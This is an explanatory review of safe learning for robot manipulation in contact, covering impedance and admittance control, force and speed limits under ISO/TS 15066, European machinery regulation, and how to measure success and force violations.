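# Safe learning for robot manipulation in contact: from compliant control to pretrained robot models

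## Why is physical contact hard to make safe for a robot that learns?

Robot manipulation involves moving, holding and changing objects, usually with an arm that carries a gripper or a tool. For a long time, safety depended on separation. A cage kept people away from the robot, and the robot's program kept the arm clear of everything except the part it had to pick up. This approach fails for many useful tasks that require the robot to press on something, such as pushing in a plug, sanding a table top, cutting a carrot or washing a patient's arm. Zhang (2026) argues in *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* that such work requires a robot to create and regulate contact, not avoid it. Safety then means keeping force, energy and motion within limits during contact. This is difficult for any robot, and more so for one that has learned its behaviour from data.

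### Which tasks are contact-rich

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as contact-rich when success requires sustained, changing physical contact in which motion and force affect each other. The survey sorts these tasks into four overlapping families. Insertion and assembly, the most common family in the research reviewed, involves pegs, plugs, gears and bolts, and the usual dangers are jamming and excessive force in a tight fit. In surface work, which includes grinding, polishing, wiping and massage, the robot must hold a steady force along a path. In object handling, such as pushing a box, opening a door or turning something between the robot's fingers, the object may tip, slip or fall. The last family is deliberate contact with people, as in feeding, dressing, bathing or ultrasound scanning.

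Obstacle avoidance falls outside the definition because a robot can complete the task without touching anything. Simple pick-and-place also falls outside, because the contact between gripper and object stays fixed once the gripper has closed. Cutting with a knife held in the same gripper is contact-rich, because the contact between the knife and what it cuts keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues also exclude throwing, hitting and catching, because the contact is momentary. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (Tsuji, Kato and colleagues, 2025) defines contact-rich tasks more loosely, as those involving continuous and complex interaction that often needs careful control of force at one or several points. Leaving out the impact tasks does not remove impact from the problem, because every wipe and every insertion begins with a tool arriving at a surface.

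### How robots learn them

A policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into a command. Its inputs may be camera images, joint angles and sometimes the wrench, which is the three forces and three torques acting at the robot's hand. An engineer can write a policy, but for contact it would have to allow for frictions, clearances and materials that nobody has measured in advance, which is the main reason for learning it instead. In most of the work that Zhang and colleagues survey, the policy outputs a target, such as a position for the tool (the setpoint), and a conventional controller computes the motor torques.

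In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good outcomes, and adjusts its policy to earn more in later trials. It can find ways of using contact that no one has shown it, but it needs a great many trials. Learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning, fits the policy to recordings of the task done well, often by a person who guides the arm or operates it remotely. Tsuji and colleagues value this method for the fine adjustments of force and position that skilled people make without being able to explain them. They also point out that these adjustments are hard to record, because an image does not show force and the hand or the object often hides the point of contact from the camera.

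Pretrained robot models use imitation at a much larger scale. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network trained on images, text and recordings of robots doing many tasks. It turns a camera view and an instruction such as "wipe the board" into robot actions. According to Zhang's thesis, developers have designed these models mainly for movement through free space.

### A mass, a wall and a limit of 30 newtons

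A one-dimensional example shows where the forces come from. Suppose the moving part of the robot behaves, at the tool, like a 2 kg mass. It faces a wall that acts as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, so a 10 N push dents the wall by 1 mm. The force limit, the largest contact force the task allows, is 30 N, and exceeding it at any moment is a violation. For comparison, *Safe haptic teleoperations of admittance controlled robots* (Pagliara, Ferrentino and colleagues, 2024) reports an average force of 7.25 N for a person writing as if on a blackboard.

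Suppose now that a small error in the camera's estimate puts the wall 5 mm too far away, and the policy commands a setpoint 5 mm behind the true surface. The controller acts like a second spring, of stiffness k_c, that pulls the tool toward the setpoint. Call the depth of the setpoint d and the depth to which the tool actually dents the wall x. The controller pulls with a force k_c(d − x) and the wall, of stiffness k, pushes back with kx. When the tool comes to rest the two forces are equal, which gives x = k_c·d/(k_c + k) and a contact force of

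F = [k_c·k/(k_c + k)] · d

This is the formula for two springs in series, and Pagliara and colleagues use it to limit the force of a remotely operated arm. With a controller of stiffness 20,000 N/m, the pair behaves like one spring of about 6,670 N/m, and 5 mm produces about 33 N, which is a violation. With a controller of stiffness 500 N/m, the pair behaves like a spring of about 476 N/m, and the same command from the policy produces only about 2.4 N.

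The softer controller also makes the result much less dependent on what the wall is made of. For the same 5 mm error, the formula gives:

| Wall stiffness | Controller at 20,000 N/m | Controller at 500 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 N/m | 4.8 N | 1.7 N |
| 10,000 N/m | 33 N | 2.4 N |
| 100,000 N/m | 83 N | 2.5 N |

These are forces at rest. The tool also has to arrive, and if it arrives at speed v it carries kinetic energy ½mv². The wall absorbs that energy as it compresses, so at the deepest point ½mv² = ½kx². Solving for x and multiplying by k gives the peak force:

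F_peak = v√(mk)

With a mass of 2 kg, a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m and an approach speed of 0.25 m/s, the force peaks at about 35 N, again over the 30 N limit, about 22 milliseconds after first touch. To stay under the limit, the tool would have to arrive at about 0.21 m/s or slower. The controller's stiffness does not appear in the formula, so softening the controller, which fixed the static case, barely changes this peak. A slower approach, a lighter arm or a padded surface would lower it.

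Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive a more general version in which the struck body can recoil. The mass m then becomes m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H), where m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and of the body it hits. The wall is the limiting case of a body that cannot move. The derivation depends only on what happens up to the greatest compression, so it holds whether or not the tool bounces afterwards. It treats the surface as an ideal spring and requires the robot's effective mass, which changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 uses the same formula for contact with people. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how to interpret the specification, calls its method of estimating the robot's effective mass simplified and inaccurate. The formula is better for showing which quantities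 matter than for predicting a sensor reading.

### Why contact resists ordinary control

Zhang and colleagues trace the difficulty to three properties of contact. The equations of motion switch abruptly, motion and force are coupled, and a command affects the force only through the motion that follows. The wall example has all three properties.

#### Switching between contact modes

The wall exerts no force on the tool until they touch. After the impact, the tool sticks to one spot if the sideways force stays within the friction cone, meaning below the normal force multiplied by a friction coefficient. Otherwise it slides along the surface. Free motion, impact, sticking and sliding are called contact modes, and each has its own equations. For a robot pushing an object across a table, *Non-prehensile Planar Manipulation via Trajectory Optimization with Complementarity Constraints* (2021) gives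 separate constraints for sticking and for sliding in either direction, and requires in every mode that the pusher only push, not pull.

The behaviour is smooth within one mode but changes abruptly between modes. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) observes that a small change in the state can therefore change the outcome considerably. For example, a peg that is a fraction of a millimetre off lands on the rim of the hole instead of entering it.

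In a simulation from *Switching control for tracking of a hybrid position-force trajectory* (2015), a 1 kg manipulator was supposed to touch a stiff surface for 0.15 seconds and follow a force profile that peaked at 7 N. Instead, it hit the surface with a large peak force, kept bouncing, and never followed the profile. Much heavier damping in the force controller stopped the bouncing, but a peak at first impact remained. Switching controllers when contact is detected can also cause a jolt that damages the robot or the object, a problem that *Towards a Framework for Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation* (2021) describes in existing methods.

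Planning ahead poses a different problem because the future modes are unknown. *Reactive Planar Manipulation with Convex Hybrid MPC* (2017) describes how the number of possible mode sequences grows combinatorially with the number of steps planned. Four possible modes at each of ten future steps give more than a million sequences to consider.

Losing contact can be as dangerous as making it. If the soft controller, with a stiffness of 500 N/m, presses on the wall with 20 N, its setpoint must lie about 42 mm behind the surface. If the tool then slips off the edge of the wall, the controller accelerates it toward that setpoint. Without damping, the 2 kg mass would reach about 0.6 m/s, three times the speed at which it can safely hit a second wall of the same kind.

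#### Motion and force together

A robot pressing a tool against a wall cannot choose both the tool's position and its force in the direction of pressing, because once the robot sets one, the wall's stiffness determines the other. Neville Hogan started from this constraint in *Impedance Control* (1985), where he argued that a manipulator in contact is not an isolated system and that controlling position or force alone is inadequate. He proposed impedance control, which makes the robot respond to contact like a mass, spring and damper with chosen properties.

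We therefore cannot tell from a planned path alone whether it is safe. Every cell of the table for the wall example uses the same path, but the force ranges from 1.7 N to 83 N. Pagliara and colleagues concede that a robot can limit force accurately through its position targets only if it knows its environment perfectly.

#### Commands that act too late

The contact force in the example is kx, where x is the depth. A motor torque immediately changes only the arm's acceleration, which then changes its speed, then the depth and the force. Control engineers say that a limit on this force has relative degree two, because they must differentiate the force twice before the torque appears in the equation.

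Suppose the tool has dented the wall by 2 mm, so the force is 20 N, and it is still moving inward at 0.2 m/s. The force is below the 30 N limit, but it will climb to about 35 N if the motors do nothing. To stop the tool in the millimetre left before the limit, the motors must pull back with at least 15 N, starting now, for about ten milliseconds. A robot that can brake with only 10 N is already certain to exceed the limit, but a monitor that compares the present force with the limit would not detect this. The force limiter of Pagliara and colleagues has this weakness. It caps the setpoint when the measured force passes a threshold, so the force always exceeds the threshold first, although the cap keeps it from growing indefinitely.

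### What learning adds

An engineer who knew the wall's properties could use the two formulas to choose a safe stiffness and speed. A learning robot is subject to the same physics, but nobody has fully inspected its policy, and the robot can also be dangerous while learning it.

The most direct danger comes from trial and error. A robot trained by reinforcement learning improves by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and in contact some of those actions press too hard. If one trial in a hundred violates a safety limit, 5,000 trials will produce about fifty violations. Tsuji and colleagues note that exploration inherently tends to exceed safety limits and that even harmless trials wear out the hardware. Training in simulation spares the hardware, but simulators model contact poorly, so a policy that behaves well in simulation may press differently on a real surface.

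For this reason researchers distinguish safe exploration, which means staying within limits while the policy is being learned, from safe execution, which means staying within them when the learned policy is in use. Neither implies the other. A policy that never exceeds 30 N once trained may have done so hundreds of times during training. Another may train on a padded fixture without a violation, then cause one on its first day with a steel part. Zhang and colleagues in places use "safe exploration" to mean learning before contact begins, but that is a different distinction, since a robot can also learn while it is pressing.

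The steel part illustrates the other danger, that a learned policy errs outside its training data. Suppose a robot with the stiff controller has practised only on foam with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. A setpoint 5 mm inside the foam's surface produces a force of 4.8 N, and nothing in the robot's training data marks the command as a bad one. The same command produces seven times the force on the wall in the example. If the two surfaces are the same colour, a policy that relies on cameras cannot tell them apart before contact. Demonstrations are of limited help because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, there is little data on failures and near misses in contact, from which a policy could learn where the limits are.

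Jumps between contact modes also make contact harder to learn, even when data are plentiful. Standard neural networks tend to fit smooth functions, while the physics of friction predicts discontinuities, extreme curvature and sometimes more than one possible outcome. *ContactNets* (2020) identifies this mismatch as a reason ordinary methods learn contact badly. A smooth fit will tend to be wrong at the moment of touch, when the force rises fastest.

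For models that take instructions in words, semantic safety is distinct from physical contact safety. Semantic safety means choosing a plan that is appropriate and harmless for the instruction and the scene, for example by declining to cut toward a hand or recognising that a vase is fragile. Physical contact safety means keeping the force, speed, energy and location of the executed contact within numerical limits. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither can replace the other. A robot told to wipe a window may pick the right cloth and the right pane, then press with 33 N because its setpoint is 5 mm too deep. It may also wipe the wrong pane but do no damage because a soft controller limits the force. Zhang and colleagues judge that current VLAs contribute to semantic safety, while limits on the contact itself still depend on the compliant controller or protective layer beneath the model.

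In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) add procedural safety, which concerns the order and preconditions of steps, and operational safety, which concerns avoiding states in which the robot should not continue on its own. They add these because errors in long tasks carry over into later steps. A robot that mistakes one socket for another can fetch the plug, carry it and line it up without any visible fault, and the mistake becomes a physical one only when the robot starts to push.

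## What counts as a safe contact, and how is it measured?

The 30 N limit on the wall was invented. For a real task, someone has to choose which quantity to limit, set the limit, and check that the robot stays below it. Standards bodies have done much of this work for contact with people, basing their limits largely on pain research. No general table is possible for workpieces, because a force that seats one connector can crack another, so the engineer has to set the limit for each part.

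### Which quantity to limit

Zhang and colleagues define safe contact by an envelope of force over time, which limits the force's size, rate of change and impulse (force added up over time), with separate limits for fragile regions or particular phases of the task. Each quantity corresponds to a different kind of damage. The table gives values for the earlier example, in which a 2 kg tool hits the wall at 0.25 m/s.

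| Quantity | Value in the example | Damage it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 35 N | Bruising, crushing, broken parts, overloaded robot joints and force sensors |
| Pressure | 35 N/cm² through a 1 cm² pad, 3,500 N/cm² through a 1 mm² corner | Cuts, punctures, dents, scratches |
| Rate of change of force | 2,500 N/s at first touch | Sudden loading, which leaves the controller little time to react |
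| Impulse | 0.5 N·s up to the deepest point | Objects tipping or flying off, people losing their balance |
| Energy | 0.06 J | Permanent deformation and fracture |
| Speed before contact | 0.25 m/s | None directly, but the robot can control it in advance |

No single measure in the table is enough to define a safe contact. A wipe at a steady 5 N for ten seconds delivers 50 N·s, a hundred times the impulse of the impact, and harms nothing, so an impulse limit makes sense only over a short window. An energy limit does not determine the force, which also depends on stiffness. The same 0.06 J that produces 35 N on the wall would produce about 112 N on a surface ten times as stiff.

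Pressure and force need separate limits because people touch both the blunt and the sharp parts of a robot. According to the German accident insurance body DGUV (2019), pressure limits are for semi-sharp surfaces and force limits are for blunt ones. DGUV hypothesises that a smaller contact area causes pain at a lower force. Sliding also loads the skin sideways. A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery*, which covers contact between people and moving machine parts, puts sliding contacts in a separate group. For the mildest group of impacts, it limits energy per area to 0.18 J/cm².

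### Limits for the human body

The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It describes four ways to do this: the robot stops when a person enters, is guided by hand, slows and keeps its distance, or limits its power and force. Zanella and colleagues point out that only power and force limiting accounts for physical interaction between the robot and the person.

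In that mode, the limit on contact is the onset of pain. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard and rules out even slight injuries. The specification lists limits for 29 places on the body. Each place has one limit for lasting contact, such as a robot pressing a person's arm against a table, and another for contact of less than half a second. The second limit is at least twice the first, because tissue tolerates a short load better.

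The pressure limits have a stronger basis than the force limits for blunt contact. They come from a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a measuring device against 100 healthy adults until they reported pain. *A Statistical Model* notes that the study's design restricts these limits to cases where a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps the body. A final report from DGUV describes the existing limits as preliminary, drawn from a literature survey and never verified on human subjects, which fits the force limits but not the Mainz pressure limits. The same report presents replacement limits for all 29 places on the body, calculated from impact and pinching tests on more than 100 people. In slides on that work, the research institute Fraunhofer IFF says the specification does not currently allow impacts to the head and neck.

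These limits address accidents in a factory, so they fit less well when a robot washes or massages someone, making contact on purpose and for minutes at a time. Such a robot should aim for a force far below the onset of pain. A frail patient may also feel pain at a lower force than the healthy adults in the Mainz study.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot cannot control the force of an accidental collision directly, but it can control how fast it moves beforehand. ISO/TS 15066 therefore models the collision as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the soft tissue. The highest permissible speed is the impact formula from the previous section, solved for speed:

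v_max = F_max/√(μk), with μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

F_max is the force limit and k is the tissue's stiffness. As before, m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

A robot might descend onto the back of a hand lying on a table. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the force limits for the non-dominant hand as 280 N in the first half second and 140 N after that. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, lists the specification's stiffness for the hand as 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. The specification allows the robot's effective mass to be estimated as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper counts as 10 kg. The table keeps the hand from recoiling, so m_H is effectively infinite and μ is 10 kg. Then √(μk) is about 866 N·s/m, and the 140 N limit gives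 a maximum speed of 0.16 m/s.

If the hand were free in the air, it would recoil and absorb less energy. With an effective mass of 0.6 kg for the hand, μ falls to about 0.57 kg and the permissible speed rises sharply:

| Situation | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on the table, lasting limit | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |
| Hand on the table, momentary limit | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |
| Hand free to recoil, momentary limit | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |

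*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) applies a force limit of 140 N when the robot may clamp the hand and 280 N when it may not. The corresponding speed limits are 0.16 and 0.32 m/s for a KUKA arm, and 0.13 and 0.26 m/s for a heavier arm from Universal Robots. In the example, however, the force on a trapped hand peaks about 18 milliseconds after first touch, well within the half-second limit for momentary contact. An engineer who applied the 280 N limit to that peak could run the robot twice as fast, but would then have to show that the robot reduces the force to 140 N within half a second. That depends on the controller, which the speed formula does not include.

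Zanella and colleagues find a more serious problem in how the specification treats trapped body parts. It lowers the force limit for lasting contact but leaves the masses in the model unchanged, as if the hand could still recoil. In the example, the 140 N limit for lasting contact and a 0.6 kg hand would permit a speed of 0.68 m/s. If the hand is against the table, an impact at that speed peaks at about 590 N, more than four times the limit. Zanella and colleagues recommend setting the body part's mass, m_H, to infinity wherever a person might be trapped, which gives the 0.16 m/s in the first row.

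Other critics find the speed limit too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls it severely conservative, partly because the shortcut often overestimates the robot's mass and partly because the derivation assumes a fully inelastic collision, with no rebound. Assuming no rebound does not make the limit too strict, since the force peaks before any rebound begins. The shortcut does often overestimate the mass, but Zanella and colleagues show that in some postures it underestimates the arm's effective mass, which makes the resulting speed limit too high.

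The tool also affects how fast the arm may move. Where pressure is the binding limit, the permissible force equals that pressure times the contact area, so halving the area halves the permissible speed. An arm with rounded covers may lose much of its safety margin when fitted with a narrow gripper, so engineers also measure contact on the finished installation, using an instrument whose spring imitates the relevant part of the body. *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* (Vincent and Dossogne, 2021) describes an ISO project to specify such tests for both lasting and momentary contact.

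### What the 2025 robot standards require

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part is for manufacturers, and its second is for companies that install robots. According to Zanella and colleagues, Annex M of the second part's 2025 edition includes the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. The new edition no longer classes robots as collaborative, only applications. A light arm that is harmless with a sponge may be dangerous with a knife, so whoever installs it has to assess the whole application. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a separate standard.

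The new editions also spell out requirements for functional safety, and Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* lists this among the key changes. Functional safety concerns the parts of the control system that people rely on to prevent harm. One example is a function that cuts motor power when the robot's hand moves faster than 0.16 m/s. To rate such a function, its developer must specify what triggers it, what it does and how quickly. The developer must also show that it detects its own faults or fails safely, and that dangerous failures are rare enough.

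Engineers express the rarity of dangerous failures as a performance level from a to e. Level b means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level d means fewer than one in a million hours. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the 2025 edition sorts robots into two classes. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only level b, while the great majority face stricter requirements.

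A neural policy does not normally qualify as a safety-rated function. A speed monitor has one input and one threshold, so its developer can state the correct output for every input and test around the threshold. Nobody can write such a specification for a network that turns camera images into arm movements. The network's errors also occur on particular inputs, such as an unfamiliar surface. Duplicating the hardware protects against a worn relay but not against these errors, because both copies make the same mistake.

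Testing alone cannot show that a policy is reliable enough to be rated for safety. To show with 95% confidence that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about three million hours of representative operation without a failure, which is about 340 years on one robot. Retraining the policy would put that evidence in doubt. Developers therefore usually leave the policy unrated and rely on separate safety-rated functions to limit speed and force or stop the arm.

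### Machine-learned safety functions in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows learned safety functions but requires an independent body to assess them. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery and components that need independent assessment, two of which involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

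Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells assessments, argues that a network counts as self-evolving even if its developers freeze it after training, because training produced behaviour that engineers find hard to predict. This is an interpretation, and courts or regulators may disagree.

The phrase about ensuring safety functions matters just as much. On a plain reading, if a learned policy wipes a table while a conventional limiter caps its force, the limiter ensures the safety function and the policy does not. A learned model that decides when to block the policy's commands would ensure one, so the heavier legal burden would fall on learned safety layers and not on the policies they supervise.

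The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed its own high-risk requirements on the same safety components. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that the European Commission must now add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

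Manufacturers thus face about eighteen months in which the regulation applies but the detailed requirements for AI may not. Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the regulation contains nothing equivalent to the AI Act's obligations, such as those on data governance and quality management. This gap is real, but the requirement for outside assessment does not depend on the missing rules.

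### Counting successes and violations

The standards concern a finished installation. Researchers who compare learning methods need to count violations over many trials, and the count depends on how they measure force. In the wall example, the force stays above 30 N for only about 16 milliseconds. A log that records the force ten times a second would miss that violation in roughly five trials out of six. A log at 1,000 readings a second would catch it, provided the signal isn't smoothed first.

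The most common measure in robot learning is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. It does not measure how hard the robot pressed. The violation rate, the share of trials with at least one violation, ignores whether the task was completed, so a robot that never touches anything scores perfectly. Zanella and colleagues remark that keeping a robot switched off would trivially satisfy the safety standards.

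Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the number of successful trials, the number with violations, and the number both successful and safe. Invented counts for two methods that insert a plug under a 30 N limit show why the last number matters:

| Outcome in 100 trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful and safe | 60 | 77 |
| Successful with a violation | 32 | 4 |
| Failed but safe | 4 | 16 |
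| Failed with a violation | 4 | 3 |
| **Success rate** | **92%** | **81%** |
| **Violation rate** | **36%** | **7%** |

Method A leads by 11 percentage points on success rate but trails by 17 on the share of trials that were both successful and safe, because many of its successes came from forcing the plug in.

Readers cannot calculate this last measure if a paper reports only the other two. With 92 successes and 36 violations, the number of safe successes could be anywhere from 56, if every violation happened in a successful trial, to 64, if all eight failures also involved violations. A single score that combines reward and penalties is even less informative because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, a low score could result from clumsy work, excessive force or mere caution.

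None of these counts distinguishes a peak of 31 N from one of 300 N, so severity needs a separate measure, such as the maximum force, the amount by which the force exceeded the limit, or the energy delivered. An average over the whole trial is unsuitable because a spike of a few milliseconds barely changes it. For a robot that learns on real hardware, violations during training also need a separate total.

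Violation rates are also uncertain when there are few trials. If a robot completes 20 trials without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 trials without a violation, the upper bound is still about 3%.

Besides the counts and their severity, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting efficiency and the variation between training runs, because reinforcement learning can give quite different results when only the random seed changes. They also recommend stating how much tuning each method received, tuning and testing under separate conditions, and repeating the tests with altered friction, stiffness or position. They suggest presenting summary statistics, trends across many trials, and recordings of single trials. A plot of force against time from one trial can reveal a spike at first touch that a summary hides, though it can't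 support a general conclusion.

### What the common benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and measures on which researchers can compare methods. Zhang and colleagues identify three that concern safety, all simulated. Safety Gymnasium sets navigation and manipulation tasks with marked hazards, and gives the robot a penalty signal alongside its reward. A method does well if it earns reward while keeping the penalty low. Safe-control-gym is closer to control engineering: it sets explicit constraints, can supply a method with partial knowledge of the system's equations, and suits methods with formal guarantees. Robust Gymnasium tests how well a policy copes when conditions shift or an adversary disturbs it.

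Zhang and colleagues consider these benchmarks few and largely abstract. They find that the benchmarks cover soft objects, tool use and multi-stage tasks too little and, above all, have no standardised evaluation of contact force. A policy could score well on a benchmark that penalises entering a marked zone, but that score would not show whether the policy can press on a connector with 20 N rather than 40 N.

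Simulators are not the main obstacle to measuring safe contact. The Factory benchmark already models threading nuts onto bolts in physical detail, and ManiSkill includes inserting pegs and chargers. Physics engines can output the simulated contact force at every step, so adding a force limit to such tasks and counting the successes that stay within it would be a modest change. The results would be only as reliable as the simulated contact.

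Research on contact with people has a similar gap. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers control the physical risks of robots built on large pretrained models, and lists physical interaction with humans among the areas with much left to study.

The lack of a common test also limits what Zhang and colleagues can conclude in their survey. They found no benchmark that compares different kinds of safety method on the same contact-rich task under matched conditions. Two of them therefore rated the methods by scoring published work against a rubric, from 1 to 5 on qualities such as strength of guarantee and speed of computation, rather than by taking measurements.

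## How does compliant control limit contact force, and what can be learned within it?

In the wall example, lowering the controller's stiffness from 20,000 N/m to 500 N/m reduced the force from 33 N to 2.4 N for the same policy command. Compliant controllers give way under load, and most learned contact policies run on top of one.

### The impedance law

For motion along one line, the mass, spring and damper of impedance control follow the law

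m·ë + b·ė + k_c·e = F_ext

where e is the tool's position minus the setpoint, ė and ë are the corresponding velocity and acceleration, and F_ext is the force that the surroundings exert on the tool. The engineer chooses the mass m, the damping b and the stiffness k_c. A real tool moves in three directions and turns about three axes, so m, b and k_c become matrices.

Stiffness sets the force per metre of deviation from the setpoint. At 500 N/m, someone who pushes the tool 1 cm away feels 5 N. Damping resists speed and removes energy. In the earlier example, the undamped tool reached 0.6 m/s after slipping off the edge of the wall. With critical damping, the smallest amount that prevents overshoot, it would reach about 0.23 m/s. Critical damping is b = 2√(m·k_c), or 63 N·s/m for a 2 kg mass on a 500 N/m spring. Mass sets how sluggishly the tool responds to a push. Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026)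 point out in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* that a robot can imitate a different mass only if it has feedback of the external force. The force at first touch peaks within about 20 milliseconds, which leaves little time for such feedback to reduce it.

To apply the law, the controller calculates the tool's position and velocity from the joint angles, then the spring and damper forces. It converts these forces into joint torques using the Jacobian, a matrix that relates joint speeds to the tool's speed. The robot needs a force sensor only if the engineer wants to change its apparent mass.

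### When to use admittance or hybrid control

Admittance control turns measured force into motion, the reverse of impedance control. The controller takes the force from a wrist sensor and calculates how a mass, spring and damper would move under it. A position controller then makes the arm follow that motion. This suits industrial arms that accept only position commands, and tasks with soft contact, such as a person guiding the arm by hand. It works less well on stiff surfaces, where the same position error produces more force. An error of 1 mm produces 1 N on foam of 1,000 N/m but 10 N on the 10,000 N/m wall, and the robot can correct it only after measuring the force. *Stability-Guaranteed Reinforcement Learning for Contact-rich Manipulation* (Khader, Yin and colleagues, 2020) also describes admittance control as better suited to non-rigid interaction. Impedance control suits stiff surfaces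 whose position is uncertain, provided the arm's motors accept torque commands.

Hybrid position-force control divides the directions of movement between two controllers. To sand a flat table, one controller maintains a force of 20 N perpendicular to the table while the other moves the tool along a path on the surface. This gives the most direct control of force, but someone has to specify which directions each controller handles, and the division must change when the tool reaches an edge. If the tool loses contact, the force controller keeps pushing, and 20 N will accelerate a free 2 kg tool to 1 m/s within 5 cm unless damping or a speed limit prevents this. Hybrid control therefore suits grinding or polishing on a surface of known shape, while impedance control suits tasks like insertion, where the direction of contact keeps changing.

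### Why the setpoint needs a limit too

When the tool rests against a surface, it presses with a force equal to the controller's stiffness times the distance from tool to setpoint, whatever the surface is made of. Even at low stiffness, a policy can therefore produce a large force by placing the setpoint far enough from the tool. At 500 N/m, a distance of 5 mm gives 2.5 N and 100 mm gives 50 N.

The remedy is to cap that distance at F_max/k_c. For a limit of 30 N, the cap is 60 mm at 500 N/m and 30 mm at 1,000 N/m. A few lines of code between the policy and the controller can enforce this using only the tool's measured position, without a model of the wall. The cap limits the spring's force, but not the impact when the tool hits the wall.

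Small commands can also add up to a large distance. Suppose a rigid surface holds the tool in place while a policy moves the setpoint 1 mm deeper, 20 times a second, each time starting from the previous setpoint. After five seconds the setpoint is 100 mm beyond the surface and the force is 50 N, although no single command looked dangerous. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) keeps the policy's corrections from accumulating by applying each one as an offset of at most 0.5 mm per axis from a planned path.

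### What the policy should output

Most policies send target poses, forces or impedance settings to the compliant controller instead of bypassing it and outputting joint torques directly. Zhang and colleagues say this helps preserve stability.

One reason is timing. Suppose a policy issues 20 commands a second, and one command sets torques that push a free 2 kg tool with 20 N. The tool gains 0.5 m/s in the 50 milliseconds before the next command. If the policy outputs a pose instead, a controller running at 500 Hz recalculates the torques 25 times in that interval, and the spring's pull weakens as the tool nears its setpoint.

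Poses and stiffnesses are also easier to check against a force limit than torques are. Multiplying a stiffness by a distance gives a force, which a simple rule can compare with the limit. The force that a torque command produces depends on the arm's posture, so the same torque limit permits different forces in different postures. A force target is even easier to check than a pose and stiffness, but it brings back the problem of lost contact.

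Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, consider torque commands safer in contact than position or velocity commands because the commanded torque limits the force. This is true of a steady push, where a stiff position controller might keep raising the torque to reach its target. But a torque limit does not limit how fast a free arm reaches a surface. In their experiments, policies that output torques also failed to learn any of the three tasks.

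### Stiffness as part of the action

Martín-Martín and colleagues proposed letting the policy set the stiffness along with the motion. In their action space, VICES, each command contains a displacement of the tool and the stiffness and damping along three axes and in rotation about them. The policy issued commands at 20 Hz, and an impedance controller turned them into torques at 500 Hz. The researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning on a simulated Panda arm, with five random seeds for each method. The tasks were passing through four points in free space, opening a door to 60 degrees, and wiping a table whose position was not given to the robot.

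The benefit depended on the task. On the door task, a fixed medium stiffness learned faster than VICES and finished with a similar reward. On the wiping task, VICES learned fastest and earned the highest reward, with a mean force of 28 N. The other action spaces led to policies that either pressed harder or pressed too lightly to wipe. The training reward penalised forces above 40 N, the real robot's payload, but a mean of 28 N does not show how often the force exceeded 40 N.

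Martín-Martín and colleagues then used the best simulated policy to wipe a whiteboard with a real arm, without retraining or a force sensor. The arm wiped more than three quarters of the painted line in eight of ten trials. In one of the failures, it moved abruptly and triggered the safety stop.

Some methods also derive stiffness from demonstrations, making the robot stiff where the demonstrated paths agree and soft where they differ. Martín-Martín and colleagues object that agreement between paths does not show how much force the task requires. A person may wipe along different paths while pressing equally firmly on each.

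Later work on reinforcement learning has tried to make the policy keep within a force limit that changes between tasks. He and Deng give their policy the limit as an input and train it in simulation to push a peg into a hole tilted by 17 degrees. The policy also outputs a gain, which scales the controller's stiffness, and a separate layer clips this gain to the range allowed for the task. Nothing enforces the force limit, which the policy learns only through penalties.

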